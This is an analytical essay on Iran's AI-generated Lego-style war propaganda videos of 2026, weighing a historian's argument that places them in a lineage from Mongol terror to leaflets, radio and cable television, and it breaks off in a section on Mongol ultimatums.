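# Iran's AI Lego videos in the long history of wartime propaganda

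## The 2026 Iran war and the Lego-style videos

Explosive Media is a small animation studio in Tehran. During Iran's 2026 war with the United States and Israel, it used artificial intelligence to make short English-language cartoons in the style of the Lego films, with rap soundtracks and toy versions of Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu as the villains. The cartoons are openly fictional. They are also propaganda, which is communication intended to move an audience towards the sender's political or military ends, whether its content is true or false. They found a very large audience abroad. In April 2026 the historian Ibrahim Al-Marashi placed them in a long line of information warfare that begins with Mongol terror and continues through leaflets, radio and cable television.

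### The war

The 2026 war was Iran's second in under a year. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, missile factories and senior officers, and the United States joined in by bombing three nuclear sites. That conflict, known as the 12-Day War, ended in a ceasefire. According to *Conflict With Iran*, a running overview by the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, mass protests broke out in Iran that December, and the government cut off the internet and killed thousands of protesters. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Their strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whose son Mojtaba succeeded him. Trump's stated aims were to destroy Iran's missiles and navy, keep it from getting a nuclear weapon and end its support for allied militias. He also urged Iranians to seize control of their government.

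Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, US bases and the Gulf states. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil and gas passes, causing a global energy shock. Nobody has a complete count of the dead. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a human-rights group's count of 1,701 civilians killed in Iran and reports that thirteen US service members died. A US strike on an Iranian elementary school killed at least 175 people, and Iranian video-makers repeatedly referred to the school in their videos.

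Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire on 8 April (still 7 April in Washington). According to *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026), Pakistan's prime minister announced an agreement on 14 June that was supposed to end the war, and three days later Trump signed it in Versailles and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed it in Tehran. Its fourteen paragraphs declared a permanent end to military operations, reopened the strait and set an extendable sixty-day deadline for a nuclear deal. Two weeks after the announcement, the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two vessels in the strait and struck back.

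The two sides agreed on 28 June to stop shooting and resume talks, a US official said in The Straits Times' *Iran, US agree to halt attacks and renew talks* (2026). That truce did not last either, and on 10 July the president said the ceasefire was over but talks would continue, according to The Straits Times' *Trump* (2026). Around the start of September, the United States was bombing Iran again. CBS News' *U.S.-Iran War Updates* reported Tehran's claim of at least 18 dead and quoted Vice President JD Vance as saying of the conflict, "I wouldn't call it a war."

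By early December 2026 there was still no settlement. The Council on Foreign Relations rates the conflict as "worsening". It says the April and June deals stopped the large-scale fighting, but both sides have traded strikes since, and Iran has kept attacking merchant ships. In the autumn Iranian forces claimed that four tankers had hit mines in the strait and caught fire, and Iran's Houthi allies in Yemen began their own offensive and attacked Saudi airports.

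### The studio

Global Affairs Canada's *Explosive Media* (2026) gives the fullest history of the studio Explosive Media. It was written by the foreign ministry team that tracks foreign information operations. The studio opened accounts on Telegram and Instagram, the two most popular platforms in Iran, on 25 June 2025, a day after the ceasefire in the 12-Day War took effect, although the study describes the war as still going on. The studio's first videos were one-minute vertical clips about the war, in Farsi and with human presenters, and few people watched them.

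The studio's starting date is somewhat uncertain. According to a BBC report republished by the Ghanaian site MyJoyOnline, the studio's videos first appeared in early 2025. An endnote in the Canadian study also suggests early 2025. The analysts write that a post on an Iranian politician's Telegram account sent followers to Explosive Media in June 2025, but their endnote dates the post to 15 January 2025. The endnote may be wrong. Either way, the studio existed for months before anyone outside Iran noticed it.

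On 7 March 2026, a week into the war, the studio switched to AI-generated videos in English with Lego-style figures. Russian and Iranian state media accounts promoted the first one on X within twelve hours. As the audience grew, the studio opened accounts on TikTok, Rumble, Threads, Bluesky and several other services, including the audio platforms Spotify and SoundCloud. Global Affairs Canada estimates that at least 83 million people saw one of the videos that month. The studio had changed its language, format and intended audience all at once, during a war that the whole world was following, so the available evidence can't isolate the effect of the Lego style. The studio also kept posting in Farsi for Iranians on Telegram, with a mixture of Lego-style figures and human presenters.

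Lego-style propaganda predates Explosive Media. 404 Media's *Iran Is Winning the AI Slop Propaganda War* (2026) cites a 2020 Chinese short film, *Once Upon a Virus*, that mocked America's handling of Covid-19. It also cites images of fake Lego sets depicting soldiers' funerals, which Russian propagandists circulated before a 2025 election in Moldova. Iranian government accounts had also posted Lego-style videos. Ars Technica's *Pro-Iran Explosive Media trolls Trump with AI-generated Lego cartoons* (2026) describes the studio's videos as more sophisticated and more scripted than the government's, and reports more than a dozen videos from the studio by 10 April.

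The people behind the videos have mostly stayed anonymous. A representative who asked the BBC to call him Mr Explosive appeared in silhouette on a video call with the broadcaster. He said that the team has fewer than ten people and uses Lego-style graphics "because it is a world language". He first denied working for the Iranian government, then conceded that it is a "customer". The group described itself to the Associated Press as Iranians working from inside the country against the West's long dominance of the media. McNeil (2026), in *AI-savvy pro-Iran groups troll America with Lego Movie-style propaganda videos*, quotes the group as saying of its work, "This time, we're doing it better."

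The studio was one part of a larger effort. *Iran's Plastic Propaganda Coup*, an analysis from the Middle East Institute at the National University of Singapore, lists satirical clips, remixed battle footage and coordinated posts by Iranian embassies alongside the animations. It calls the Lego-style clips an unqualified success, though this refers to the attention they won.

### What a viewer sees

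In one video McNeil describes, a plastic Iranian commander raps at Trump, "You thought you ran the globe, sitting on your throne." He then promises to turn every base into "a bed of stone". Meanwhile, the toy Trump falls into a bullseye built of "Epstein files", the US government's investigative records on Jeffrey Epstein, the American financier and convicted sex offender. The joke takes a few seconds, and viewers can follow it without knowing anything about Iran.

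A video from 29 March is more solemn. Azernews describes a procession of the dead that includes the 290 people killed when a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, then Rachel Corrie, an American activist killed in Gaza in 2003, and victims of the wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. The "children of Epstein Island" join them. Then missiles launch, giant statues of Trump and Netanyahu collapse, and the last frame reads "ONE VENGEANCE FOR ALL".

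Other plots follow the American news closely. In the studio's video for the April ceasefire, Iranian officials press a big red button labelled "back to the stone age", turning one of Trump's own threats against him, while Trump throws a chair at his generals. *Toy company treads gingerly on Lego-style pro-Iran videos* (Combs, 2026) describes a cartoon in which Trump has a nightmare about what would follow from bombing Iran's civilian infrastructure. It ends with him in tears, eating a taco, a reference to the nickname "Trump Always Chickens Out", which only someone who follows American politics would know.

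Iranian state media aired their own two-minute clip in the same style, *Narrative of Victory*, which is easy to confuse with the studio's work. The entertainment site We Got This Covered summarised a Daily Beast story about it in *Iran just used Lego to go after Donald Trump, and it's jaw-dropping*. According to that summary, the clip opens with Trump, Netanyahu and Satan reading a folder labelled "Jeffrey Epstein File". Trump loses his temper and hits a red button, and a missile with a US flag on it flies towards an Iranian classroom. An Iranian soldier picks a child's backpack out of the rubble and launches missiles in reply. The summary does not credit Explosive Media.

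### The toy company and the platforms

The Lego Group, the Danish firm that makes the bricks, has no part in the videos, which copy the look of its figures without permission. From April 2026 Combs asked the company several times for a comment, by email, web portal and LinkedIn. The company did not reply, but a public relations firm that represents it eventually wrote, "There's no comment from the Lego Group." The trade press seems to have received no comment either. Williams (2026) reported in *PLASTIC FANTASTIC* on 1 May that the company was avoiding the subject.

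In 2020, after a Chinese state-media group used very similar bricks in an animation, a Lego representative told reporters, "We weren't involved in making the animation in any way." Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on Iran, contrasts that reply with the company's silence in 2026. He suspects that Lego wants to avoid offending anyone over a polarising war. His colleague Max Meizlish suggests that it may fear Iranian hackers. Both are guessing from outside the company. The 2020 reply was also only a mild disavowal, with no threat of legal action, so the contrast with 2026 is smaller than it may seem.

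YouTube went further than Lego and terminated the studio's channel for breaking its rules on "spam, deceptive practices and scams", which do not concern trademarks. In early May, Combs found that the studio had faced no other penalty and that its videos were still appearing on almost every other platform.

On 13 July, days after the ceasefire had collapsed, a Greek news site published *Iran's Lego team* (Θωμά, 2026), an interview with the studio's members whose introduction called their videos "now legendary". On 2 December, Iran's state broadcaster PressTV reported in *Iranian animation studio explosive media featured in World's 500 Most Influential Muslims* (2026) that the publication featured the studio for its short animations about the war. PressTV has an interest in the story, and "featured in" could mean anything from a place on the list to a passing profile. The report does show that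 Iranian state media were still advertising the studio's fame nine months after its first Lego-style video.

### Propaganda, psychological operation, slopaganda

Propaganda is the broadest name for what Explosive Media makes. Soldiers and military historians often use a narrower term, "psychological operation", for a planned use of messages or displays in a conflict to change the emotions, reasoning or behaviour of a chosen foreign audience. Netanyahu carried one out early in the war when he released a video that used AI to make him appear to speak Farsi as he urged Iranians to overthrow their government. The White House also published a stream of war memes with clips from American television and sport, but McNeil reports that it aimed them at Americans, which makes them domestic propaganda rather than a psychological operation.

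By the same test, Explosive Media moved from one category to the other on 7 March 2026. Its Farsi clips of 2025 were aimed at Iranians, while the English videos are aimed at foreigners. Neil Lavie-Driver, an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge, thinks they are meant to stir up enough discontent with the war to make the West give in. This is an outsider's interpretation, since no planning document has surfaced. But the label fits whether the studio takes orders from the Iranian state or acts on its own, because the definition does not depend on who does the planning.

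Journalists have preferred a newer word, slopaganda. *Slopagande* (Fines Schlumberger, 2026) traces its history. "Slop" appeared on internet forums around 2022, and from 2024 the programmer Simon Willison popularised it as a name for poor, mass-produced AI content that nobody asked for. In March 2025 the philosophers Michał Klincewicz and Mark Alfano and the independent researcher Amir Ebrahimi Fard combined it with "propaganda" in an academic paper. They defined slopaganda as unwanted AI-generated content spread to manipulate beliefs for political ends. Usage has since loosened. Eighteen months after the paper, the campaign group Reset Tech found that most people who produce such material have no political aim and want the advertising money that divisive posts bring in.

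The original definition of slopaganda fits the Lego-style videos only in part. They are AI-made and political, but "unwanted" poorly describes cartoons that so many people chose to share. Emma Briant, a propaganda scholar whom the BBC consulted, finds "slopaganda" too weak a word for content she calls "highly sophisticated". The three authors also worried most about messages that an AI system tailors to each recipient's personality and beliefs, whereas Explosive Media posted its cartoons for anyone to watch. The videos do fit a plainer definition, AI-generated content used as propaganda, which implies no judgment of their quality.

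## Al-Marashi's argument from the Mongols to AI video

Al-Marashi, a historian of modern Iraq, argues that AI video continues a long series of new propaganda media and, unlike the earlier ones, is not limited by borders. He made the argument in an essay for The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. Business Day in South Africa also ran the essay on 24 April, as *Digital weapons fabricate realities that easily transcend adversaries’ borders* (2026). It is only about a thousand words long and leaves much unproved.

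### The historian and the dossier

Al-Marashi teaches at California State University San Marcos and at IE University in Spain. *Ibrahim Al-Marashi*, his author page at the British publisher Comma Press, lists an Oxford doctorate on Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and two co-written books on Iraqi history. He also has unusual experience with propaganda, because a government once made some from his research.

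On 30 January 2003, while trying to win support for invading Iraq, Tony Blair's government released a 19-page dossier on Saddam Hussein's security services and passed it off as intelligence. Al-Marashi tells the story in New Lines Magazine's *From the Dodgy Dossier to the Cambridge Controversies* (2024). Pages 6 to 14 were copied almost word for word from his work, down to a misplaced comma. Blair's staff also made the text more alarming. Al-Marashi had written that Iraqi intelligence was "aiding opposition groups in hostile regimes", and they changed "opposition groups" to "terrorist organizations". On 5 February the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, praised the "fine paper" at the United Nations. Channel 4 News exposed the copying the next day, and Alastair Campbell, Blair's communications director, eventually apologised by fax.

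Accounts differ on what the officials copied. Comma Press and the New Lines essay both say it was the doctoral thesis. In *The “Dodgy Dossier”*, written much closer to the events, Al-Marashi (2006) says they copied an article he had published in the *Middle East Review of International Affairs* in September 2002 and took the rest from two other published sources. This earlier account is more exact and probably the better one.

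The copying affected him for years. A Turkish headline called him "The Man Who Started the Iraq War", students in Istanbul put up posters demanding that he go, and he resigned from his first teaching job. In Iraq in 2004 he found a newspaper report saying that Saddam's government had been pleased with the plagiarism, because it suggested that the case for war needed fabricated evidence. It is a pity that he mentions none of this in the 2026 essay, because the dossier fits badly into a history organised by technology. It was a plain text document that drew its authority from a false account of its sources.

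### From word of mouth to TikTok

Al-Marashi's first premise is that information warfare is as old as war. People have used propaganda, deception and psychological operations for millennia to influence an enemy's decisions and morale. He cites the 13th-century Mongols, who he says destroyed whole cities so that word of mouth would frighten others into surrender. Historians may dispute this example, but his premise doesn't depend on it.

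Next he argues that each new medium gave wartime propagandists a new way to reach people. From the Second World War to the Gulf War of 1991, aircraft dropped leaflets that spread rumours and propaganda. In the Vietnam War, the North Vietnamese broadcaster Trịnh Thị Ngọ, whom American soldiers called Hanoi Hannah, taunted them in English with lists of their positions and casualties. In Rwanda in 1994, radio broadcasters incited genocide. In 1991, cable television let viewers at home watch a war around the clock instead of waiting for the evening news. Social media followed, and AI video is the latest medium.

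The order is roughly right, though he skips film and ordinary broadcast television. The critic Michael Arlen was already calling Vietnam the "living-room war" in the 1960s. A bigger problem is that his examples differ in audience and purpose. The Mongols and Hanoi Hannah addressed an enemy. The Rwandan broadcasters urged their own listeners to kill their neighbours. Cable news in 1991 mostly reached the public of the countries doing the bombing, and Al-Marashi complains that its coverage leaned towards national interests. Only the leaflets, the radio taunts and (if he is right about their purpose) the Mongol massacres count as psychological operations. Hanoi Hannah is the closest example on his list to Explosive Media, because both address an enemy audience in its own language and make fun of its war.

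He then divides AI video into two kinds. Some videos present invented events as real, such as attacks or officials begging for a ceasefire. Others are openly fictional, and he calls the Lego-style cartoons the most notable case. He explains why both kinds unsettle people using the French theorist Jean Baudrillard's idea of "hyperreality", in which a simulation feels more real than the thing it imitates.

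### The medium and the message

The last step depends on the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan's phrase "the medium is the message", which Al-Marashi takes to mean that a medium conveys something whatever its content. He reasons that Iranian, American and Israeli AI videos have opposite content but share a medium, which is new because anyone can make the videos and watch them anywhere. Pamphlets, radio and television could not cross an adversary's borders in the same way. He calls the result a new era of "borderless, decentralised, viral, digital public diplomacy".

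In *Understanding Media* (1964), McLuhan defined a medium's message as the change of scale, pace or pattern that it brings to human life. One of his examples was the railway, which produced new kinds of cities and work regardless of what the trains carried. By that definition, the message of AI video would be the change it has made to the scale, speed or organisation of propaganda, and crossing borders is at most one part of that change.

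Al-Marashi also leaves unclear which medium he means. He writes about AI videos shared on social media, which combines a way of making videos with a way of distributing them. Social media carried videos across borders well before anyone could generate one from a typed prompt, and a film with human actors can travel just as far on TikTok. AI may well explain how a team of fewer than ten people made so many polished cartoons in a few weeks, but that concerns production rather than distribution. A writer on the opinion site Europinion avoids the problem by applying McLuhan's phrase to the platforms. The writer argues that social media users expect speed, irony and cultural references, so a video that fits those habits has more influence than one that only imitates them superficially.

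"Anyone" and "anywhere" are also somewhat too broad. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ has pointed out that the Iranian government blocks internet access for its own people while its officials post freely on foreign platforms. The White House's war memes were meant for Americans, not foreign audiences. *What to learn from Iran's outperformance in its meme war*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, describes their intended audience more narrowly, as young men already inclined to back their own side. Al-Marashi treats all three governments' videos as attacks on an opponent's narrative, which describes the Iranian videos much better than the American ones.

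### What the essay leaves open

Al-Marashi writes that digital technology and AI have "exponentially increased the speed, scale and sophistication of information manipulation". He may be right, but he measures none of the three. He does not say how long an AI video takes to make, how many Iran produced, or how either figure compares with those for leaflets or radio broadcasts.

Al-Marashi's only figures are view counts from the 12-Day War. The three most-watched deepfakes drew a combined 100 million views, and an image of a downed Israeli F-35 fighter drew 23 million on TikTok. These counts indicate how widely something spread, but not how many people saw it or how quickly or cheaply it was made. The F-35 image is also an odd example because, by his own account, it came from a flight simulator game. If so, it shows that a crude fake can go viral without AI. He gives no figures for the Lego-style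 videos, saying only that they mocked Israel and the United States "very successfully" and gained "enormous traction".

On cost, Al-Marashi says only that people can now make such propaganda "easily". He says even less about deniability. He calls the cartoons Iran's and never names Explosive Media, so his readers would not learn that the studio's account of its ties to the government has shifted. This omission makes his phrase "public diplomacy" awkward, because the term usually means a government openly addressing a foreign public. He mentions that both states and non-state actors use AI video, but he doesn't ask which of them made these cartoons.

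Al-Marashi gets three details wrong. He dates William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* to 1983 and credits it with coining "cyberspace", but the novel came out in 1984, and Gibson had already used the word in a 1982 short story, "Burning Chrome". Neither mistake affects the argument. The third matters slightly more. Al-Marashi attributes both "liar's dividend" and "truth decay" to legal scholars and uses them for the distrust that AI fakes produce. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined "liar's dividend", but "truth decay" comes from the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, where Jennifer Kavanagh and Michael Rich used it in 2018 for the shrinking role of facts and analysis in American public life. They were describing a decline that was well under way before generative AI was any good, so their term lends little support to the idea that AI is the cause.

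### Was it the first AI war?

Al-Marashi suggests thinking of the fighting of 2025 and 2026 together as "the first TikTok war and the first major AI war". Journalists had already called Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine the first TikTok war, and the 12-Day War could also be considered the first major AI war on its own.

*The First AI War*, by Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking organisation based in Canada, takes that position. Factnameh's staff had covered elections and the 2022 protests, when misinformation mostly meant old or wrongly captioned pictures. When explosions hit Tehran on 13 June 2025, they expected more of the same but found none, because residents were posting so much real footage. Some people even dismissed genuine photographs as fake. Soon after Iran fired back, AI-generated fakes appeared in several languages and in larger quantities than the fact-checkers had seen before.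 They call it the "first" AI war because of the volume and quality of the fakes and how easily anyone could get the tools. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) used similar language that July. Under the heading "AI: The New Face of Propaganda", it opened with a video of smoke over Tehran's bombed Evin prison.

Since Al-Marashi's label covers both wars, he and Factnameh hardly disagree. Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, rejects the label. In the May 2026 interview *Lego, Hip-Hop, And Deepfakes*, the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty asked him whether this was the first real AI war, and he replied, "I wouldn't say that personally." Lesser pointed out that Iranian state media had already spread deepfakes during the 12-Day War. That is evidence against giving the title to the 2026 war alone, but not against Al-Marashi's label. Years earlier, Lesser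 had also tracked the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, using AI-generated pictures of burning ships during their attacks in the Red Sea. This shows that AI propaganda in wartime predates 2025, though the pictures are weak evidence for calling the Red Sea attacks a major AI war.

Lesser does consider Iran's success with foreigners new. In 2025, he says, Iran aimed much of its fake material at Iranians, to convince them that their forces were winning. Its earlier attempts to use AI on foreign audiences had not worked particularly well. By 2026 Iranian propagandists had learned to address Americans through hip-hop and Lego, and sympathetic Americans were apparently suggesting what to put in the next video. He calls the Lego-style videos probably one of the most successful propaganda efforts he has seen Iran direct at foreigners. That is a notable concession from someone at a think tank hostile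 to Tehran, but he is judging the attention the videos received and has no measurements of changed opinions.

Some of the disagreement is only about words. Arab Reform Initiative's *AI and the US-Israel-Iran War* deals with automated weapons and software that helps commanders make decisions, and an "AI war" in that sense has nothing to do with cartoons. The Strategist's label, "the world's first AI meme war", is narrower and easier to defend. These writers' evidence suggests that AI fakes first flooded a major war in June 2025, and that AI-made propaganda first won a mass foreign audience in 2026. A single label for both years hides that difference, which matters here because the Lego-style videos belong entirely to 2026.

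### A break with solemn propaganda

Unlike Al-Marashi, who starts from a lineage, Stephen Treacy of University College Cork starts by contrasting Iran's wartime posts with earlier propaganda. His RTÉ analysis of 16 April 2026, *How Iran turned Lego videos and social media memes into weapons*, describes the propaganda of earlier wars as formal, centralised and easy to recognise. Governments issued posters, commissioned films and broadcast speeches. Iran's wartime posts look like ordinary online entertainment, and Treacy thinks this is what has changed.

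His explanation relies on what he calls the attention economy. Propaganda now appears in the same feed as sports highlights and celebrity gossip, so it first has to stop people from scrolling past. A careful, accurate official statement may achieve little if nobody looks at it. People watch a cartoon because it is strange and funny, and they see its politics along with the joke. The propagandist also doesn't have to rebut Trump's threats if the joke already makes the audience hear them as tantrums. In Treacy's view, governments are bad at this because lawyers and officials review every post until it is no longer spontaneous, while looser networks can copy a trend the same day.

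One of Treacy's best examples involves no AI. After Trump demanded, with expletives, that Iran open the Strait of Hormuz, the Iranian embassy in Zimbabwe replied on X that "we've lost the keys". A diplomat could have posted that at any time since Twitter began. If Treacy is right, the decisive changes are in tone and in how many people have to approve a post, and AI video is useful but not essential to this approach. Al-Marashi gives the technology a much larger role.

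Treacy overstates how solemn the past was. 404 Media notes that America's enemies aimed cartoons at its troops in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, and Hanoi Hannah's taunts weren't solemn either. He may also underrate the White House, which he describes mainly through its formal statements. Its clips borrowed from the game *Call of Duty* and from SpongeBob SquarePants, and according to The Strategist its press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, claimed more than 2 billion impressions for them. That figure comes from an interested party, and an impression may only mean that someone scrolled past a post, but anyone who judges propaganda by the attention it gets can't dismiss it outright.

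His use of psychology is also shaky. He cites the "pratfall effect" as evidence that visible mistakes change how people rate someone's competence and appeal. In the original 1966 experiment, Elliot Aronson and colleagues found that a clumsy accident made a highly able person more likeable and a mediocre one less so. By that logic, mockery could endear a leader to people who already admire him.

Emerson Brooking, who studies online conflict, agrees that the Lego-style videos are the real innovation of the war but gives a different reason. In the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes*, he observes that they run for several minutes and tell a story that viewers get only if they watch the whole video. The White House clips strike him as a series of explosions with no story. His account seems to conflict with Treacy's description of the content as fast and frictionless. Perhaps the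 odd look attracts viewers in the first few seconds and the story keeps them watching.

IPIS, a research institute attached to Iran's foreign ministry, had published much the same thesis as Treacy's a day before him. Its essay, *Paradigm Shift in Media Warfare* (2026), describes a "remarkable transformation" in which success depends more on visibility, emotion and cultural fit than on factual credibility. The ministry's embassies were posting the jokes, so the institute was in effect praising its colleagues. The essay is better evidence of how Iranian officials understood the campaign than of whether it worked.

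### An Iranian tradition

Hamid Dabashi, a professor of Iranian studies at Columbia University, also traces a lineage for the videos, but a national one. In *Beyond Propaganda*, published on 1 May 2026, he objects to Western journalists who dismiss the videos as mere propaganda. He argues that they have "a long and complex genealogy" in Iranian cultural and political expression, and he reads them as satire of two leaders' imperial pretensions and military incompetence. He is not neutral about the leaders, whom he calls "bellicose warlords". Even if the videos are good satire with deep roots, they can still be propaganda.

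Others have also drawn connections to the past. The anthropologist Narges Bajoghli, in Equator's *Everything is Shock and Awesome*, is reminded of *Staging a Revolution*, an earlier book by Dabashi and Peter Chelkowski about the visual culture of Iran's revolution. In *The Offline Origins of Iranian ‘Slopaganda’*, an essay from Tel Aviv University, Kantz Feder (2026) traces Iran's narrative strategy to decades of in-person cultural diplomacy. She is responding to analysts who credit a new generation of creators linked to the Revolutionary Guards and fluent in American pop culture.

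The history of Iranian political art can begin to explain why this campaign came from Tehran. The history of media cannot, because people in every capital had the same software. Iran's artistic tradition accounts for some of the videos better than others. The procession of the dead in the video of 29 March, with its roll of martyrs and promise of vengeance, looks like the work of people raised on revolutionary imagery. Trump weeping over a taco draws more on American late-night television. Bajoghli suggests that the older imagery could reach viewers abroad because they needed no knowledge of Shia Islam to understand it, only a memory of what happened in Gaza. She thinks the video-makers recognised an audience that already existed, because years of watching atrocities online had made anticolonial ideas common sense for many young people around the world.

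## Terror as a message: the Mongol comparison

Mongol terror is the oldest example in Al-Marashi's history. Many of the best-known cases come from Genghis Khan's invasion, begun in 1219, of the empire of Sultan Muhammad of Khwarazm in Central Asia and Iran. Ata-Malik Juvayni, a Persian official in Mongol service, described the invasion a generation later in *The History of the World-Conqueror*. By his account, the Mongols relied on rumour but also sent envoys ahead with terms, and they usually gave a city the chance to accept them.

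### Submit or perish

In the spring of 1220 Genghis Khan sent two generals and 30,000 men after the fleeing sultan. The people of Balkh met them with food and gifts, and the Mongols installed an overseer but otherwise left the city unharmed. The people of Zava, a town in the region of Khorasan, shut their gates and refused them supplies. The Mongols were in a hurry and rode on. As they left, the townspeople beat drums and shouted insults from the walls. The Mongols turned back, got over the walls on the third day and killed everyone they saw. Juvayni writes that people across Khorasan were terrified when they heard.

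At Nishapur, the generals' next important stop, the city's leaders sent out three men with presents. The Mongols gave them a document with a red seal and a copy of a decree from Genghis Khan, addressed to the emirs, the "great ones" and "the numerous common people". Anyone who submitted would receive mercy, along with his wives, children and household, while anyone who refused would die with his whole family and household. One of the generals also advised them not to rely on their walls or their numbers.

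Genghis Khan let the inhabitants of Bukhara live but conscripted the fit young men for his attack on Samarkand, according to a passage by Juvayni reprinted in the textbook *Ways of the World with Sources*. Johannes Gießauf explains in *A Programme of Terror and Cruelty* that the Mongols drove such conscripts in front of the army to fill in moats and absorb arrows, and expected defenders to hesitate before killing their own countrymen.

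Frightened people spread the news themselves. Sultan Muhammad reached Nishapur a few weeks before his pursuers, alarmed its people with talk of the Mongols, and urged them to scatter. In *On The Tatars, 1220-1221CE*, the Arab historian Ibn al-Athir recorded stories that he admitted were hard to believe. In one, a lone Mongol horseman ordered eighteen travellers to tie each other up. They had begun to obey when one of them, who later told the story, stabbed the horseman.

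Baha-al-Mulk, a former governor of Merv who had gone over to the Mongols, tried to exploit fear of them. He wrote to the city that 7,000 Mongols and 10,000 conscripts were approaching, but he had only seven Mongols with him. When his messengers arrived, Merv's leaders questioned them one at a time, discovered the truth and killed the messengers.

### When surrender pays

A city's leaders had to choose between fighting and surrendering, and both were gambles. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a city of 10,000 people has a 20 per cent chance of holding out. If it does, 500 people die, but if it falls, the Mongols kill everyone. If the city surrenders, its leaders think there is a 90 per cent chance that the Mongols will keep their promise, in which case 1,000 men die as conscripts. If the Mongols break it, all 10,000 people die.

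On average, the city then loses 0.2 × 500 + 0.8 × 10,000 = 8,100 lives if it resists and 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,900 if it surrenders. The other two rows of the table each change one belief. In the second, the leaders expect a fallen city to lose only 2,000 people in an ordinary sack. In the third, they believe the threat but think there is only a 10 per cent chance that the promise will be kept.

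| What the leaders believe | Average deaths if they resist | Average deaths if they surrender | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both the threat and the promise | 8,100 | 1,900 | Surrender |
| The promise but not the threat | 1,700 | 1,900 | Resist |
| The threat but not the promise | 8,100 | 9,100 | Resist |

A massacre could persuade other cities to surrender only if the Mongols also spared some that did. Ibn al-Athir wrote that the Mongols "spared none". Balkh and Bukhara show that this was untrue, but cities had no reason to surrender if they believed it.

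With these numbers, however, surrender is the better choice whenever the promise has more than about a 21 per cent chance of being genuine, because the alternative is so bad. This may help explain what happened at Merv in February 1221. Genghis Khan's son Tolui surrounded the city, and its governor, who saw no other way out, accepted "fair words and promises" and came out with gifts. The Mongols then emptied the city and killed almost everyone except 400 artisans and some children. People in Merv had earlier paraded and executed captured Mongols, so Tolui may have thought the city had lost any claim to mercy. At Herat he made a similar offer and kept it for everyone but the garrison of 12,000, according to the encyclopaedia article *Mongol invasion of Khorasan*. Herat later rebelled, and the Mongols destroyed it too.

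Fear also wore off. Juvayni writes that once the first Mongol columns had passed, people began to think of them as a storm that had blown over. Militiamen in Tus killed the Mongol overseer and sent his head to Nishapur. Nishapur resisted the next Mongol force, and an arrow from its walls killed Genghis Khan's son-in-law. When Tolui arrived in April 1221, the people of Nishapur asked for mercy and offered tribute, but he refused. His men had orders to leave not even cats and dogs alive, and they killed everyone except 400 craftsmen.

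### What historians doubt

Gießauf argues that the terror was deliberate, and some of his evidence is hard to interpret any other way. Thomas of Spalato, a churchman in what is now Split, wrote that in the winter of 1241–42 the Mongols heaped bodies along the Danube and rode up and down the bank with dead children on their lances to frighten the Hungarians on the other side. Gießauf also quotes the historian David Morgan, who compares Genghis Khan's reasoning with President Truman's over Hiroshima and Nagasaki and considers the method's success indisputable.

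Al-Marashi goes further, writing in Business Day that the Mongols destroyed cities "just so word of mouth would spread". Juvayni, however, says the motive at Nishapur was revenge for the death of Genghis Khan's son-in-law. John Masson Smith, whom Gießauf cites, has suggested possible demographic reasons for the massacres. A chapter in *The Cambridge World History of Genocide* examines whether the Mongols used massacre and deportation to create their state. A fast-moving army also had an obvious military reason not to leave hostile cities behind it.

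Some of Juvayni's details are hard to explain if the Mongols only wanted publicity. After the first massacre at Merv, more Mongol troops arrived and killed people who had come out of hiding. During a later massacre there, a man helping the Mongols gave the call to prayer to lure out survivors. At Nishapur, Tolui left 400 men behind to kill anyone they found alive. An army that wanted only to spread the news would have let more witnesses go. The massacres probably served several purposes, and spreading fear was one that the Mongols understood and exploited.

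The casualty figures are even less reliable. According to Juvayni, a respected citizen of Merv and some helpers spent thirteen days counting the dead and reached more than 1.3 million. They would have had to count about 100,000 bodies a day, or more than one a second without stopping. Chroniclers give even higher totals for Nishapur and Herat. The writer Jack Weatherford calls such numbers preposterous, and Morgan doesn't treat them as statistics either.

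Juvayni also had reasons to be careful about what he wrote. Encyclopaedia Iranica concludes that he must have finished the book after the Mongols made him governor of Baghdad, and his employers benefited from a reputation for destroying anyone who defied them. Baku Research Institute's *Long live Mongol Iranzamin* notes that historians at the Mongol court emphasized the brutality, especially towards cities that submitted and then rebelled. Some of the huge death tolls may therefore have been part of the threat. But Juvayni did more than repeat the Mongols' message. Encyclopaedia Iranica cites the scholar Claude-Claire Kappler, who thinks he was encouraging educated readers to read between the lines.

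Even if the totals are worthless, the destruction was real. The military history site Weapons and Warfare cites archaeology and says that only Bukhara and Urgench, of the great cities the Mongols sacked, were rebuilt on the same site. The effects of their capture of Baghdad in 1258 are more disputed. Michal Biran, in *Violence and Non-Violence in the Mongol Conquest of Baghdad (1258)* (2021), objects to the popular view that the city's fall caused the decline of Islamic civilisation as a whole. She calls it anachronistic and notes that it revived when people began using the conquest as a metaphor for the American occupation.

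### Cairo refuses

Two years after the fall of Baghdad, Genghis Khan's grandson Hülegü invaded Syria. Kings and Generals (2020), a history podcast, describes how Aleppo resisted and fell in less than a week, while Damascus surrendered and escaped destruction. People in Cairo could compare what happened to the two cities. Egypt's new sultan, Qutuz, was a Mamluk, one of a class of soldiers bought as slaves in childhood, many from steppe peoples the Mongols had conquered.

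Hülegü's ultimatum reached Qutuz in the early summer of 1260. In the version recorded by the Egyptian historian al-Maqrizi, Hülegü tells him to "learn from the example of others." He boasts that his armies have slaughtered most of the inhabitants of the lands they conquered, and warns that weeping will not move them. He insults Qutuz as one of the Mamluks who had fled Mongol swords. He says far less about mercy, apart from a closing blessing on those who submit.

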